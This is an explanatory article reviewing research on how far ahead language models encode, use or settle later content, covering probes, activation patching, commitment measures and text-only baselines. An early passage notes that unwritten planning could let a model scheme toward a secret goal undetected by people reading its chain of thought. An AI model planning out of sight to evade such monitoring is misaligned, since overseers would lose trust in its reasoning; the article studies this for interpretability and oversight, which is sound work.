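# Measuring how far ahead language models commit to upcoming content

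## What it means for later output to be settled in advance

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It has no separate place to draft a sentence before writing it, but some of what it will write later can already be present in some form in the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers' estimates of how far ahead this goes range from a word or two to a whole line of verse, and much of the variation comes from measuring different things under the same name.

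*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the natural continuation is "an accountant". The model writes "an" first, but "an" is correct only because the next word begins with a vowel sound. Before "bookkeeper", the article would be "a". So either something about the later word influences the model's choice of article, or the model has some shortcut to "an".

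People who oversee AI systems care about this because much of their monitoring consists of reading what a model writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer or action. If the answer stopped changing before the reasoning began, the reasoning may be a poor guide to where the answer came from. Hanna and Ameisen worry that unwritten planning could let a model scheme, meaning work towards a secret goal, without alerting anyone who reads its output. Psychologists have debated a much older version of the question, about people. Some hold that speakers prepare a large unit before they start to talk (advance planning), others that they prepare small pieces and keep preparing while they talk (incremental planning). *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) takes it as known that humans think ahead while speaking, which they do, though psychologists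 disagree about how far.

### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate generation with the opening "So long and thanks for". In a simplified vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. If "all" is chosen, the program appends it to the text, runs the network again on the longer text and gets new probabilities, with "the" now at .77. Models of this kind generate all their text by repeating these steps.

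The network supplies only the probabilities, and a separate rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would follow "So long and thanks for" in about a third of runs. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* calls sampling the most common method in practice, usually with a setting called temperature, written τ. If u(w) is the network's raw score for token w, its probability is

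p(w) = exp(u(w)/τ) / Σ exp(u(v)/τ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. At τ = 1 "all" keeps its .44. At τ = 0.5 it rises to .59, and at τ = 0.1 to .95, which is nearly greedy.

Whether later output is already fixed depends partly on the decoding method, which is outside the network. With the accountant prompt, greedy decoding might give "an accountant" every time, while sampling from the same network might occasionally give "a bookkeeper". The network's internal state at the word "is" would be identical in both cases.

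The network turns incoming text into output probabilities through a series of layers, usually between a dozen and a hundred. A hidden state is the vector of numbers the model computes at one token position and one layer. The accountant prompt has six words. If each is one token, a model with 40 layers computes 240 hidden states before it writes anything. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of overwriting it, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the successive vectors at a position as a shared channel, the residual stream, through which the parts of the network exchange information.

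Some of those parts work on a single position. Others, the attention heads, carry information from one position to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, give a simplified formula for what attention computes at position i:

a(i) = Σ α(i,j) x(j), summed over all j ≤ i.

Here x(j) is the vector at position j and α(i,j) is a weight for how much position j contributes. The condition j ≤ i means that information flows only forwards. The hidden state at "is" can draw on "financial" and "records" but not on "accountant", which has not been written yet, so anything it contains about "accountant" is a forecast from the prompt. Once the model has written "an", it can use attention either to retrieve that forecast from the position of "is" or to go back to "financial records" and work out the occupation afresh, and the written text looks the same in both cases.

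Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it is not obvious why such a forecast should exist. A forecast of "accountant" is easy to explain because it helps the model predict "an". In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify two ways a model can come to represent information that does not help with the next token. First, errors at later positions send a training signal back through attention to earlier positions, which rewards the model for storing information early. They call this pre-caching, a term from earlier work. Second, a transformer, the standard design for these networks, applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it is not.

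They checked this with small two-layer models and a toy task. The first half of each sequence was random tokens, and the second half repeated the most frequent tokens from the first. During the random half, tracking the most frequent token does not help predict the next one, yet the researchers could read that token from the hidden states. When they blocked both routes during training, the readout became much weaker. Information about later text can therefore end up in a hidden state for different reasons, some of which have little to do with planning in the everyday sense.

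Researchers examine hidden states mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen property, such as the coming occupation, from hidden states. If it succeeds, the property is decodable. An intervention changes the hidden state and lets the model continue. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state during generation, while activation patching replaces the hidden state with the corresponding one from another run.

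### Readable, causal, settled

The claim that the model has planned "accountant" by the time it reaches "is" could mean three things. It could mean that "accountant" is readable from the hidden state at "is". It could mean that this hidden state causes the model to write "accountant" two tokens later. Or it could mean that nothing after "is" will change the word to "bookkeeper". People use the phrase "planning horizon" for all three.

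Readability is the easiest to test. A researcher collects many prompts of this sort, records the hidden states at the last token, trains a probe to predict the upcoming occupation from them, and tests it on new prompts. *ParaScopes* (2025) defines planning as success at this kind of readout: a model plans at some scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. This definition is testable but too broad. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

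A probe can also infer the later content itself. If the hidden state encodes only "financial records", a strong enough probe can learn that accountants go with financial records and output a forecast the model never made. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, review such criticisms, including the finding that probes can read out features a model does not use for its task. They instead compress blocks of hidden states into short codes and measure how much the codes for earlier and later blocks have in common. This method needs no probe, but it still measures association, and they say they do not treat the number as a direct measure of planning.

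Testing for causation requires an intervention. One can suppress whatever represents "accountant" in the hidden state at "is", let the model continue, and see what it writes. If "accountant" disappears, the model was planning forward, meaning that an early internal representation caused a particular later word. Hanna and Ameisen also require backward planning, in which the representation shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one. In the example, the word in between is "an", so suppressing "accountant" should push the model towards "a". They contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" anyway, because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

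Under greedy decoding, restarting the model from "is" and checking whether it always reaches "accountant" can't show whether the outcome was settled at "is", because the model will always reach it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that this result is a tautology, since a deterministic procedure restarted on its own path reproduces that path. The same test would count the last word of a long essay as settled before the model writes the first word.

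Their alternative is to look at probabilities. At every position before the answer appears, they compute how likely the model is to continue with each of a fixed set of answers. For two answers this comes down to one number, the difference of the log-probabilities:

δ = log p(answer A) − log p(answer B).

The commitment point is the earliest position after which the preferred answer no longer changes. Zhang and colleagues also require δ to have an absolute value of at least 2 there, which corresponds to about 88 percent confidence in the preferred answer of the two. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment point to the first visible statement of the answer.

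Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "is" the model gives "an accountant" a probability of .60 and "a bookkeeper" .20. Then δ = log 3, or about 1.1, which is below the required margin of 2. When the model writes "an", it all but rules out "bookkeeper", and δ rises well above 2. The commitment point therefore comes just after "an", and the lead is one token. With a required margin of 1, the commitment point would be at "is" and the lead would be two tokens. Someone might object that when "bookkeeper" is the only rival, "an" already settles the choice, so there is no lead at all under the stricter margin. If the model samples, it will write "a bookkeeper" in one run out of five from the same hidden state. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main experiments and left sampling to later work.

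Whether a model represents a later word, whether that representation affects its output, and whether the word is already settled are separate questions, and their answers can differ in real models. Some of the smaller Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested represent "accountant" but still fail to write the "an" that should precede it. A representation can also affect the output while the outcome is still open. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when about to write the second line of a couplet, represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes. Suppressing one of two candidates can change the ending, which shows that the suppressed word was affecting the output and that the other was still available.

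Later output can also be nearly certain without depending on a representation of it in the current hidden state. Suppose the full sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" is added before the prompt, so that the same opening appears twice. It is then nearly certain, well before the second "is", that the model will output "accountant" again. Yet erasing "accountant" from the hidden state at the second "is" might change nothing, because attention can copy the word from the first sentence later.

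Zhang and colleagues studied all of this in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. The preference became stable before the verdict appeared, and linear probes could recover δ from the hidden states. But steering the hidden states moved δ only slightly and did not reliably flip the written answer. This is weak evidence against a causal role, since a steering vector can be too small or applied in the wrong place. It does mean that a stable, readable preference should not be reported as a way to control the answer.

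### What the distance depends on

A planning horizon is the greatest distance ahead at which a particular kind of content passes a particular test for already being represented, used or settled. The number means very little unless the kind of content and the test are both stated.

How far ahead a model commits may depend on the kind of content. To choose "an" before "accountant", a model strictly needs only the information that the next word starts with a vowel sound, and a hidden state could carry that without specifying the word. The general topic, money and bookkeeping, might be predictable several sentences ahead. Other researchers study a rhyme, the answer to a question, a later event in a story, or an action such as deleting a file, and there is no reason to expect models to commit to all of these equally far ahead.

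Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained separate probes to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer across twelve tasks. How early a probe could detect the final answer depended on the task. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on their tasks, the answer was not detectable until the model had counted the last digit. On easier questions, a rough signal of the answer was present from the start of the chain of thought. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as pattern-matching on the question, not as a sign that the model had worked out how to reach the answer.

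A less obvious problem is that the unit of measurement makes horizons hard to compare. Most studies count tokens, but these depend on how a program splits up text. Jurafsky and Martin show a German title of 12 words that becomes 27 tokens, whereas English tokens mostly match words. A horizon of six tokens could therefore be a whole phrase in English but barely two words in German. Some results are given in lines of verse or steps of reasoning, which have no fixed length in tokens. *ParaScopes* reports decoding the equivalent of five or more tokens of future context from small models. This figure is an amount of information, but it is easy to misread as a distance.

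Whether an example counts as planning can depend on the choice of test, regardless of what the model does. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) also require causal evidence, and their conditions look much like Hanna and Ameisen's. Suppressing the representation of a future token must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned one, and remove the planned one from the output. Hanna and Ameisen use "an accountant" as their basic case of planning, but if "accountant" is a single token, the example could never count under a literal reading of Nainani and colleagues' definition. The next token is "an", and no token comes between it and "accountant", so the second condition can't be met.

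## Reading upcoming content from hidden states

The easiest way to estimate a planning horizon is to measure how far ahead a probe can decode upcoming content from a model's hidden states. A probe shows only that the content is decodable, but it needs no interventions and works on almost any text.

### Probing at a chosen distance

To measure a horizon this way, a researcher saves the hidden state at every position and layer, chooses a distance k, and labels each hidden state with the token k positions later. For "Someone who handles financial records is", the state at "is" gets the label "an" when k is 1 and "accountant" when k is 2. The researcher trains one probe for each layer and distance, scores it on new texts, and plots the scores against k. The estimated horizon is the largest k at which the score is above some cut-off.

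Papers number these distances differently. Several count the next token as zero, so their "one token ahead" is k = 2 here. Papers also differ in whether the model or people wrote the text, which slightly changes what the probe measures. It predicts the model's own future output in the first case, but on human-written text it measures how well the hidden state anticipates someone else's words.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) were the first to focus on reading tokens well beyond the next one from a single hidden state. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers, and tried to read tokens up to four ahead. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they wanted to know whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York".

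The simplest probes were linear. One used the hidden state at "in" to predict the final-layer hidden state one position later, and GPT-J's output layer converted that prediction into a token. The most successful method used activation patching. It copied the hidden state at "in" into an unrelated prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue from there. An ordinary prompt such as "Tell me something about" worked poorly, so the researchers replaced its words with ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens.

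This learned prompt recovered GPT-J's own prediction for the token two ahead more than 48% of the time. A baseline based only on how often pairs of tokens occur together was right 20.1% of the time. The linear probes were right about a quarter of the time at layer 14, where the learned prompt did best.

The gap between the two results may overstate how much the hidden state contains about "York" that a linear probe can't reach, because the two methods had different information. When testing for "York", Pal and colleagues also gave the patched run the word "New", while the linear probe had only the hidden state at "in". Some of the 48% could therefore come from GPT-J continuing "New" in the usual way. The ordinary prompts also had "New" and got only about a fifth right, so it can't be the whole explanation, but training the ten vectors may also have made GPT-J better at guessing from it. Running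 the learned prompt without the copied hidden state would show how much of the 48% comes from "New".

The 48% also depends on the choice of test positions. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where it gave more than 90%. Accuracy on multi-token names like "New York" was 44%, no higher than on other text, so the result does not come only from such names.

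### Reading ahead in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is a harder case because the later text depends on work the model has not done yet. The probes that Xu and colleagues trained to predict later tokens, reasoning length and final answers share one design, called Tele-Lens. For a hidden state H and a target δ tokens ahead, up to eight, it computes

H′ = GeLU((H + e(δ)) A) B

p = softmax(H′ L).

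The learned vector e(δ) indicates how far ahead to predict. The matrix A reduces the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a standard nonlinear function that mostly suppresses negative values, and B expands the result back to the hidden state's size. L is the model's output matrix, which stays frozen during training, and softmax turns L's output scores into probabilities. The version that predicts the final answer omits e(δ), and the version that predicts the length replaces L with a layer that outputs a single number.

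The squeeze keeps the probe fairly small. A hidden state in the larger of the two models has 5,120 numbers, so A and B together have about 2.6 million weights, compared with 26 million for a full square matrix. But 2.6 million weights are still more than enough for the probe to learn associations of its own.

Their twelve tasks are of three kinds:

- Three need an explicit procedure. Parity is the even-or-odd counting task, Cycle asks whether a path connects two points in a graph, and Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum obtainable from a list without using neighbouring numbers.
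- Five involve mathematics or logic: GSM8K, MATH, AIME, MuSR and Zebra.
- Four mostly test knowledge or reading comprehension: CSQA, MMLU, QuALITY and GPQA.

Every task has a fixed set of possible answers, so the answer probe selects from only 20 tokens. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 generated plausible wrong options to create this set.

The two models were Qwen3-32B, used as released, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. After training, its reasoning was much shorter, averaging about 1,300 characters compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. They treat the trained model as an upper bound on planning for these tasks because its reasoning is more stable and decisive. But that also makes its text more regular, and so easier to predict for reasons unrelated to planning.

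The results for the next eight tokens fit this worry. In the trained 7B model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then fell. It stayed high further ahead mainly on tasks like Parity and Cycle, where the model repeatedly writes nearly the same kind of line. Probe accuracy was much lower on every task for Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning is less formulaic, with an especially large drop on the formulaic tasks.

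Similarly, on most tasks the probes could not reliably predict the total reasoning length from the start of the chain. The apparent exceptions were Parity and Subsum, where the reasoning length is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which the model has already read. The probes did badly on Cycle, where the reasoning length depends on how far apart two points are along a path, and the model has to trace the path to find that distance.

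On Parity, the score of the probe for the final answer jumped at the last digit. As the trained 7B model counted through the digits one by one, the probe scored 51% just after the second-to-last digit, where guessing would give 50%, and 97% just after the last. In Qwen3-32B, the score rose from 51% to 94%.

The hidden states may still contain a running count. In one published example, 18 of the 41 digits are the digit to be counted. Even a perfect count of the first 40 would barely help predict whether the total is odd or even, because the last digit has a nearly 50% chance of changing the answer. The probe would therefore score close to 50% with or without a running count. It finds no sign that the model combines its count with the last digit early, although that digit is in the prompt from the start. Qwen3-32B also scores no better than chance on Parity when it has to answer without a chain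 of thought, so there may be no answer to read until the model finishes counting.

Xu and colleagues regard the early signal on easier questions as mere pattern-matching because, on almost all tasks, the early probe was less accurate than the same model's direct answers without reasoning. Qwen3-32B scores 77.6% on CSQA when answering directly and 82.3% with a chain of thought. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the direct answer uses the whole network, while the probe is a small adapter that reads one layer at one position and could miss information the model has.

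The early signal is good enough to be useful. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B skipped its chain of thought whenever the probe was confident about the answer within the first five tokens. It skipped 16.2% of CSQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the Parity questions, and average accuracy over the twelve tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points. The final answers came from the model rather than the probe, so this shows that the probe can recognise easy questions, but not that the answer was already fixed.

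### Comparing hidden states without a probe

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained probes, using a model of 0.3 billion parameters that wrote sentences from an artificial grammar. Their two-layer probes took as input all the hidden states of a prefix, meaning the text up to some point. The probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token. The researchers partly attributed this to the large size of the input.

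They also give an example of how probe scores can mislead. Suppose X is one of ten non-zero numbers, chosen at random. One target is always 0. Another equals X half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts the first target perfectly, even though X contains no information about it. The probe makes many mistakes on the second target, about which X contains a good deal of information. Comparing raw accuracy across distances has the same problem if tokens are easier to guess at some distances than at others.

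Their own method compares compressed codes for two sets of hidden states. The first set contains the hidden states of the prefix, at every layer but the last. The second is a single final-layer hidden state from later on, which fixes the probabilities for the token written there. The measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one code from knowing the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

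where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the codes are unrelated, it is zero. If knowing the prefix code always halves the number of equally likely later codes, it is one bit. They then divide each value by the largest one in the same experiment to get normalised mutual information. The largest value is therefore always 1, and the rest only show how other distances compare with it. If the largest were 2 bits, a score of 0.2 would mean 0.4 bits.

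In the grammar task, a prefix has about 135,000 numbers on average, and the compressor reduces them to one of 256 codes. It reduces each later state to one of 64. The researchers tested the method on constructed data with known mutual information, and it ranked the cases correctly. But the compression could easily discard a forecast of a particular word, so a low score is weak evidence that the prefix contains no such forecast.

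Small models with the same design as GPT-3 Small were trained from scratch on each task. In the grammar task, the score was highest for the next token and about a fifth as high for the token ten places after it. The score fell just as rapidly for the 0.3-billion-parameter model. In this task, most of the information the prefix gives is therefore about the next few tokens.

The path-finding tasks showed a different pattern. The prompt lists a graph's connections in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In the short version, which has two intermediate nodes, the prefix contained more information about the second of these than about the first. In the longer version, which has four, the scores also stayed high for later nodes.

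Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. For the short version, the way they built the graphs offers a simpler explanation. The goal has only two neighbours, both on correct paths, so the model can find the last step by looking for connections that include node 2. The start has at least four neighbours, two of which lead to dead ends. Because the later node is easier to work out from the prompt, one would expect to find more information about it. The model still has information about a later token before it writes the earlier one, but it needn't have worked backwards through the whole path to get it.

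They used the same graphs to study branch awareness, which is whether the prefix also contains information about correct answers that the model does not give. Each graph has two correct paths with no middle nodes in common, plus decoys that never reach the goal. Using only problems the model solved, they divided the prefix's mutual information with the unused correct path by its mutual information with a decoy. The ratio was 7.60 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones, so in both cases the prefix shared more information with the unused path than with the decoy.

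The two ratios are hard to compare because the researchers encoded short paths whole but averaged over single nodes for long ones. It is also unclear how much "awareness" the ratios demonstrate. To solve the problem, the model has to distinguish nodes that lead to the goal from nodes that don't, and this would leave traces of both correct paths even if the model never compared them.

### Training on several future tokens at once

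In multi-token training, developers add extra predictors for later tokens and use their errors, along with the usual next-token error, to update the model. After training, they can discard these predictors and have the model generate one token at a time. If hidden states contain little information about later tokens because ordinary training hardly rewards storing it, multi-token training should increase how much a probe can recover.

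It made no consistent difference in the small models of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. On the grammar task, mutual information fell only slightly more slowly. Accuracy rose from 60% to 85% and the branch ratio from 1.45 to 1.82 on long paths, but both fell on short paths.

Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, found a clearer effect in models of about 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, where multi-token training generally made later tokens easier to predict from the last layer and the next token harder. They trained each model from scratch on filtered web text, using either ordinary training or one of several multi-token methods, and then used linear probes on the last layer to predict up to 20 tokens ahead. The probes used held-out web pages, so they measured how well the models anticipated human text.

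The loss at the next token matters because everything the model writes depends on next-token prediction. One measure is perplexity per byte, roughly the number of equally likely options the model faces for each byte of text. Ordinary training gave 1.683, which is better than a version of the method used for DeepSeek-V3 (1.762) and two versions of a method from Meta (1.698 and 1.712).

LightMTP, their own method, is meant to avoid this loss. During training, a small extra network reads the last hidden state and predicts the hidden states that the model will compute at layer 16, up to four positions later. Since the targets are vectors, the model does not have to commit to particular words. The two main versions had perplexities of 1.683 and 1.684, practically the same as with ordinary training, and made later tokens moderately easier to read from the hidden states.

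To compare methods, they define an anticipation cost:

anticipation cost = (rise in bits per byte at k = 1) / (gain in probe accuracy at k > 1).

Four LightMTP variants had the lowest ratios of loss to gain, and the DeepSeek-style method's ratio was about a hundred times that of the best variant. A method with a small gain can still have a low ratio if its loss is close to zero, so someone who mainly wants hidden states that are easy to read might reasonably choose a method with a higher ratio and a larger gain.

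More readable hidden states can go together with better planning. Czinczoll and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target. On targets not seen in training, the model with ordinary training solved 46.4%, the best LightMTP model 56.7%, and one of the Meta versions 58.9%. The LightMTP and Meta models were also more likely to write a first equation that left the target within reach. But a higher probe score does not in itself make a model better. When the researchers added a term to LightMTP's training that made hidden states at different positions less alike, probe accuracy on later tokens rose while general language performance got worse.

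### How the settings change the horizon

All these estimates depend on measurement choices, such as which layer to probe. In GPT-J, the last layer was best for reading the next token, but middle layers were best for the tokens after it, so probing only the last layer would underestimate how much the hidden states contain about later text. To read the final answer, Xu and colleagues used layers three quarters of the way up (layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in the trained 7B model). In an eight-layer model trained on web text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found the most information about both the next token and the one after it in the last layers.

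The best layer depends on the model and the target, so it makes sense to test every layer. But if a researcher tests 64 layers and reports the best one, some of its lead over the others will be luck. The researcher should choose the layer using one set of texts and report its score on another.

The accuracy measure can matter as much as the layer. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies a Future Lens probe to the choice between "a" and "an", and reports that agreement for the word after the article peaks at around 90%, in late layers. This is a top-five score, while the 48% for GPT-J in *Future Lens* counts only the first guess. The newer study also uses sentences built around this one choice, whereas *Future Lens* used a broad mixture of texts. The two numbers are therefore almost no use for judging whether one model anticipates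 more than another.

The measured horizon also depends on the cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe's top-five accuracy at distances one to eight is 85, 60, 45, 38, 33, 30, 27 and 25%, and that always guessing the five most common tokens gives 25%. The horizon is two tokens if the cut-off is 50%, and seven if the probe only has to beat the common tokens. Both are fair descriptions of the same curve. The "next two tokens" in the Tele-Lens results comes from a similar 50% cut-off, which doesn't correspond to any particular change in the model. Normalised mutual information has no natural cut-off, so "a fifth after ten tokens" describes how fast the curve falls, not where planning ends.

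The furthest distance tested also limits how much look-ahead a study can find. *Future Lens* tested up to four tokens ahead, *SEED* (2026), a method for faster generation, up to five, and Tele-Lens up to eight. Testing only short distances can change which model seems to look further ahead. In the experiments by Czinczoll and colleagues, upcoming content was easiest to read from one of the Meta versions at distances of two to five tokens, but from twelve tokens on it was harder to read from that version than from the model with ordinary training.

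Of these choices, the baseline probably matters most. Predicting common tokens is a weak baseline, but on general text it was enough to reduce the horizon to less than eight tokens for the linear probes in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). A text-only baseline, which sees the same preceding words as the model, is usually much harder to beat.

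## Telling foresight from predictable text

Hanna and Ameisen describe a counting model that outputs only 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its later outputs are as easy to predict from its text as from its hidden states, since anyone who sees the "4" can name the number ten places later. A probe can therefore succeed for reasons other than planning. The earlier text may be enough to predict the later text, the probe may have learned the task itself, or the experiment may let the probe find the answer by elimination.

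### How predictable the text already is

Most text is less regular than counting, but chat models write more predictably than one might expect. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step. For an output of N tokens it is

B = exp( (1/N) Σ H(t) ), with H(t) = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

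where H(t) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next-token probabilities at step t, averaged over the texts the model might have written so far. A model that always has four equally likely options has a branching factor of 4. For the counting model it is 1.

In outputs sampled from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their aligned versions. Base models are trained only to predict text, while aligned versions are trained further to be helpful and safe. At the start of a response, the gap could be tenfold, for example 12 versus 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion plausible continuations and the aligned model about six.

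The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer. Inserting unexpected text temporarily raises it, so Yang and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the model conditioning on its own earlier output. A probe should therefore predict further ahead in an aligned model than in a base model, and further near the end of a response than near the beginning, even if neither model prepares later text in advance. This may explain why Xu and colleagues' Tele-Lens probe could predict unusually far ahead in the formulaic reasoning of the 7B model they trained. Predictability also complicates studies of human speech.

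A low branching factor doesn't rule out planning, since a model that had settled on an ending would have few options along the way too. It also doesn't mean that everything important is settled. If a model writes 100 tokens that are all certain except for one "yes" or "no" with even odds, the branching factor is only 2^(1/100), or about 1.007.

### What a text-only baseline can show

The usual control for predictable text is a text-only baseline. Researchers give it the same target and the same training and test examples as the probe, then measure how much better the probe predicts the target from hidden states.

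How much hidden states add to predictions based on prompt features depends heavily on what is being predicted. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they added about three percentage points or less when predicting whether an answer would be correct, but 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. Hidden states plausibly help more with refusal because it is the model's own behavior, whereas a question's difficulty can often be guessed from its wording.

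The result of such a comparison also depends on how good the text-only predictor is. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used BERT, an older model that is good at classifying text, to check whether wording alone reveals if a chain of thought will succeed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response to predict whether the answer would be correct. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.641 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, and the hidden states beat it by 0.118. But a fine-tuned language model predicted better than the word-count classifier from the same text, and the study concluded that, across different questions, the hidden states did not beat every text-only predictor. With only the word-count baseline, the hidden states would have looked more informative than they were.

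This control has a more fundamental limit. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain any information about the future that the text lacks. With greedy decoding, a copy of the model run on the same text would predict the output perfectly. Beating a baseline therefore shows that the information is easier for that particular predictor to extract from the hidden states than from the text. Failing to beat one doesn't show that the model has no forecast, because the model and the baseline may both have computed the same one.

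For this reason, a single probe score is not much use. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) recommends reporting results for the baseline alone, the hidden states alone, and the two combined, along with the gain from adding the hidden states. Its baseline used several kinds of information about the model's output. In one setting, hidden states detected errors well by themselves but added little to this baseline, while on multiple-choice questions they still added something.

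### Properties of a whole response

The broadest claims about readable futures come from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They used the hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that would appear in a story
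- the multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The main experiments covered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and their base versions. Small probes with one hidden layer predicted all six properties better than chance. They also worked, though less accurately, when tested on a different dataset for the same task, such as a second set of mathematics problems. Within each model family, larger models gave better results. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the chat models did much worse than the probe.

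Dong and colleagues call this planning, but they compared the classification probes with random guessing, not with what a reader could predict from the prompt. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem will probably get a longer answer than a request for a date, and a hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer from any model. Testing on a second dataset doesn't remove these cues, because similar questions contain similar ones. The probes also predicted length better in chat models than in base models, perhaps partly because the chat models' responses are more uniform.

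They also applied the probes partway through responses. Accuracy at predicting the animal and whether an answer was correct started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the larger goal. But they had trained these probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, so the dip could mean that later hidden states store the same information differently. The rise would be expected as the text reveals more about what is being predicted.

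Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept only the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict which would appear. In Llama-3-8B, the probe worked about as well as in the original study. For the causal test, they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They then used activation patching to replace the hidden states at the last prompt token, in every layer, with those from the other prompt.

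If those hidden states determined the animal, patching them should have produced the other prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched (Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters), and in more than 70% of cases the animal didn't change. Llama-3-8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had used, responded to patching more than the others did.

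The patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model could still attend to the original first sentence. The choice of animal might also be spread over several positions. Even so, the hidden states from which the probe decoded the animal mostly did not control it, which is a serious problem for calling the readout a plan. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal hardly lead up to it. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

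### Event types in stories

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests long-range readability much more carefully, and measures distance in story events instead of tokens. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story", sampling at a temperature of 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol identified 23,355 main events in the stories and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. An event could have more than one label. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories and accepted 91.9% of them by majority vote.

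The researchers used linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. For each model, they used 300 stories to train the probes, 100 to choose settings such as the layer, and 100 for the final test. They scored the probes by average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks events that have a label above events that don't. A predictor that gives every event the same score has an average precision equal to the label's base rate, the fraction of events that have it.

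The two main text-only baselines used an embedding model from Google, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Both received exactly the text that the story-writing model had written up to that point. One embedded the whole story so far at once, and the other averaged over its parts. The table gives the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels, and the number of consecutive events ahead for which the hidden states significantly beat the base rate.

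| Model | Base rate | Better text baseline | Hidden states | Events ahead above base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | .472 | .611 | .701 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | .430 | .602 | .643 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | .473 | .673 | .754 | 9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | .466 | .575 | .656 | 4 |

Compared with the base rate, every model has a horizon of at least four events. Compared with both text baselines, the hidden states have a significant advantage for the next event, but not for any later event in any model. At five events ahead in Mistral, the better text baseline beat the hidden states by .057. Jung and colleagues suggest that unresolved conflicts and relationships make some kinds of later event more likely without determining which event comes next. If two characters have been feuding for a page, both a reader and a probe can predict more trouble between them.

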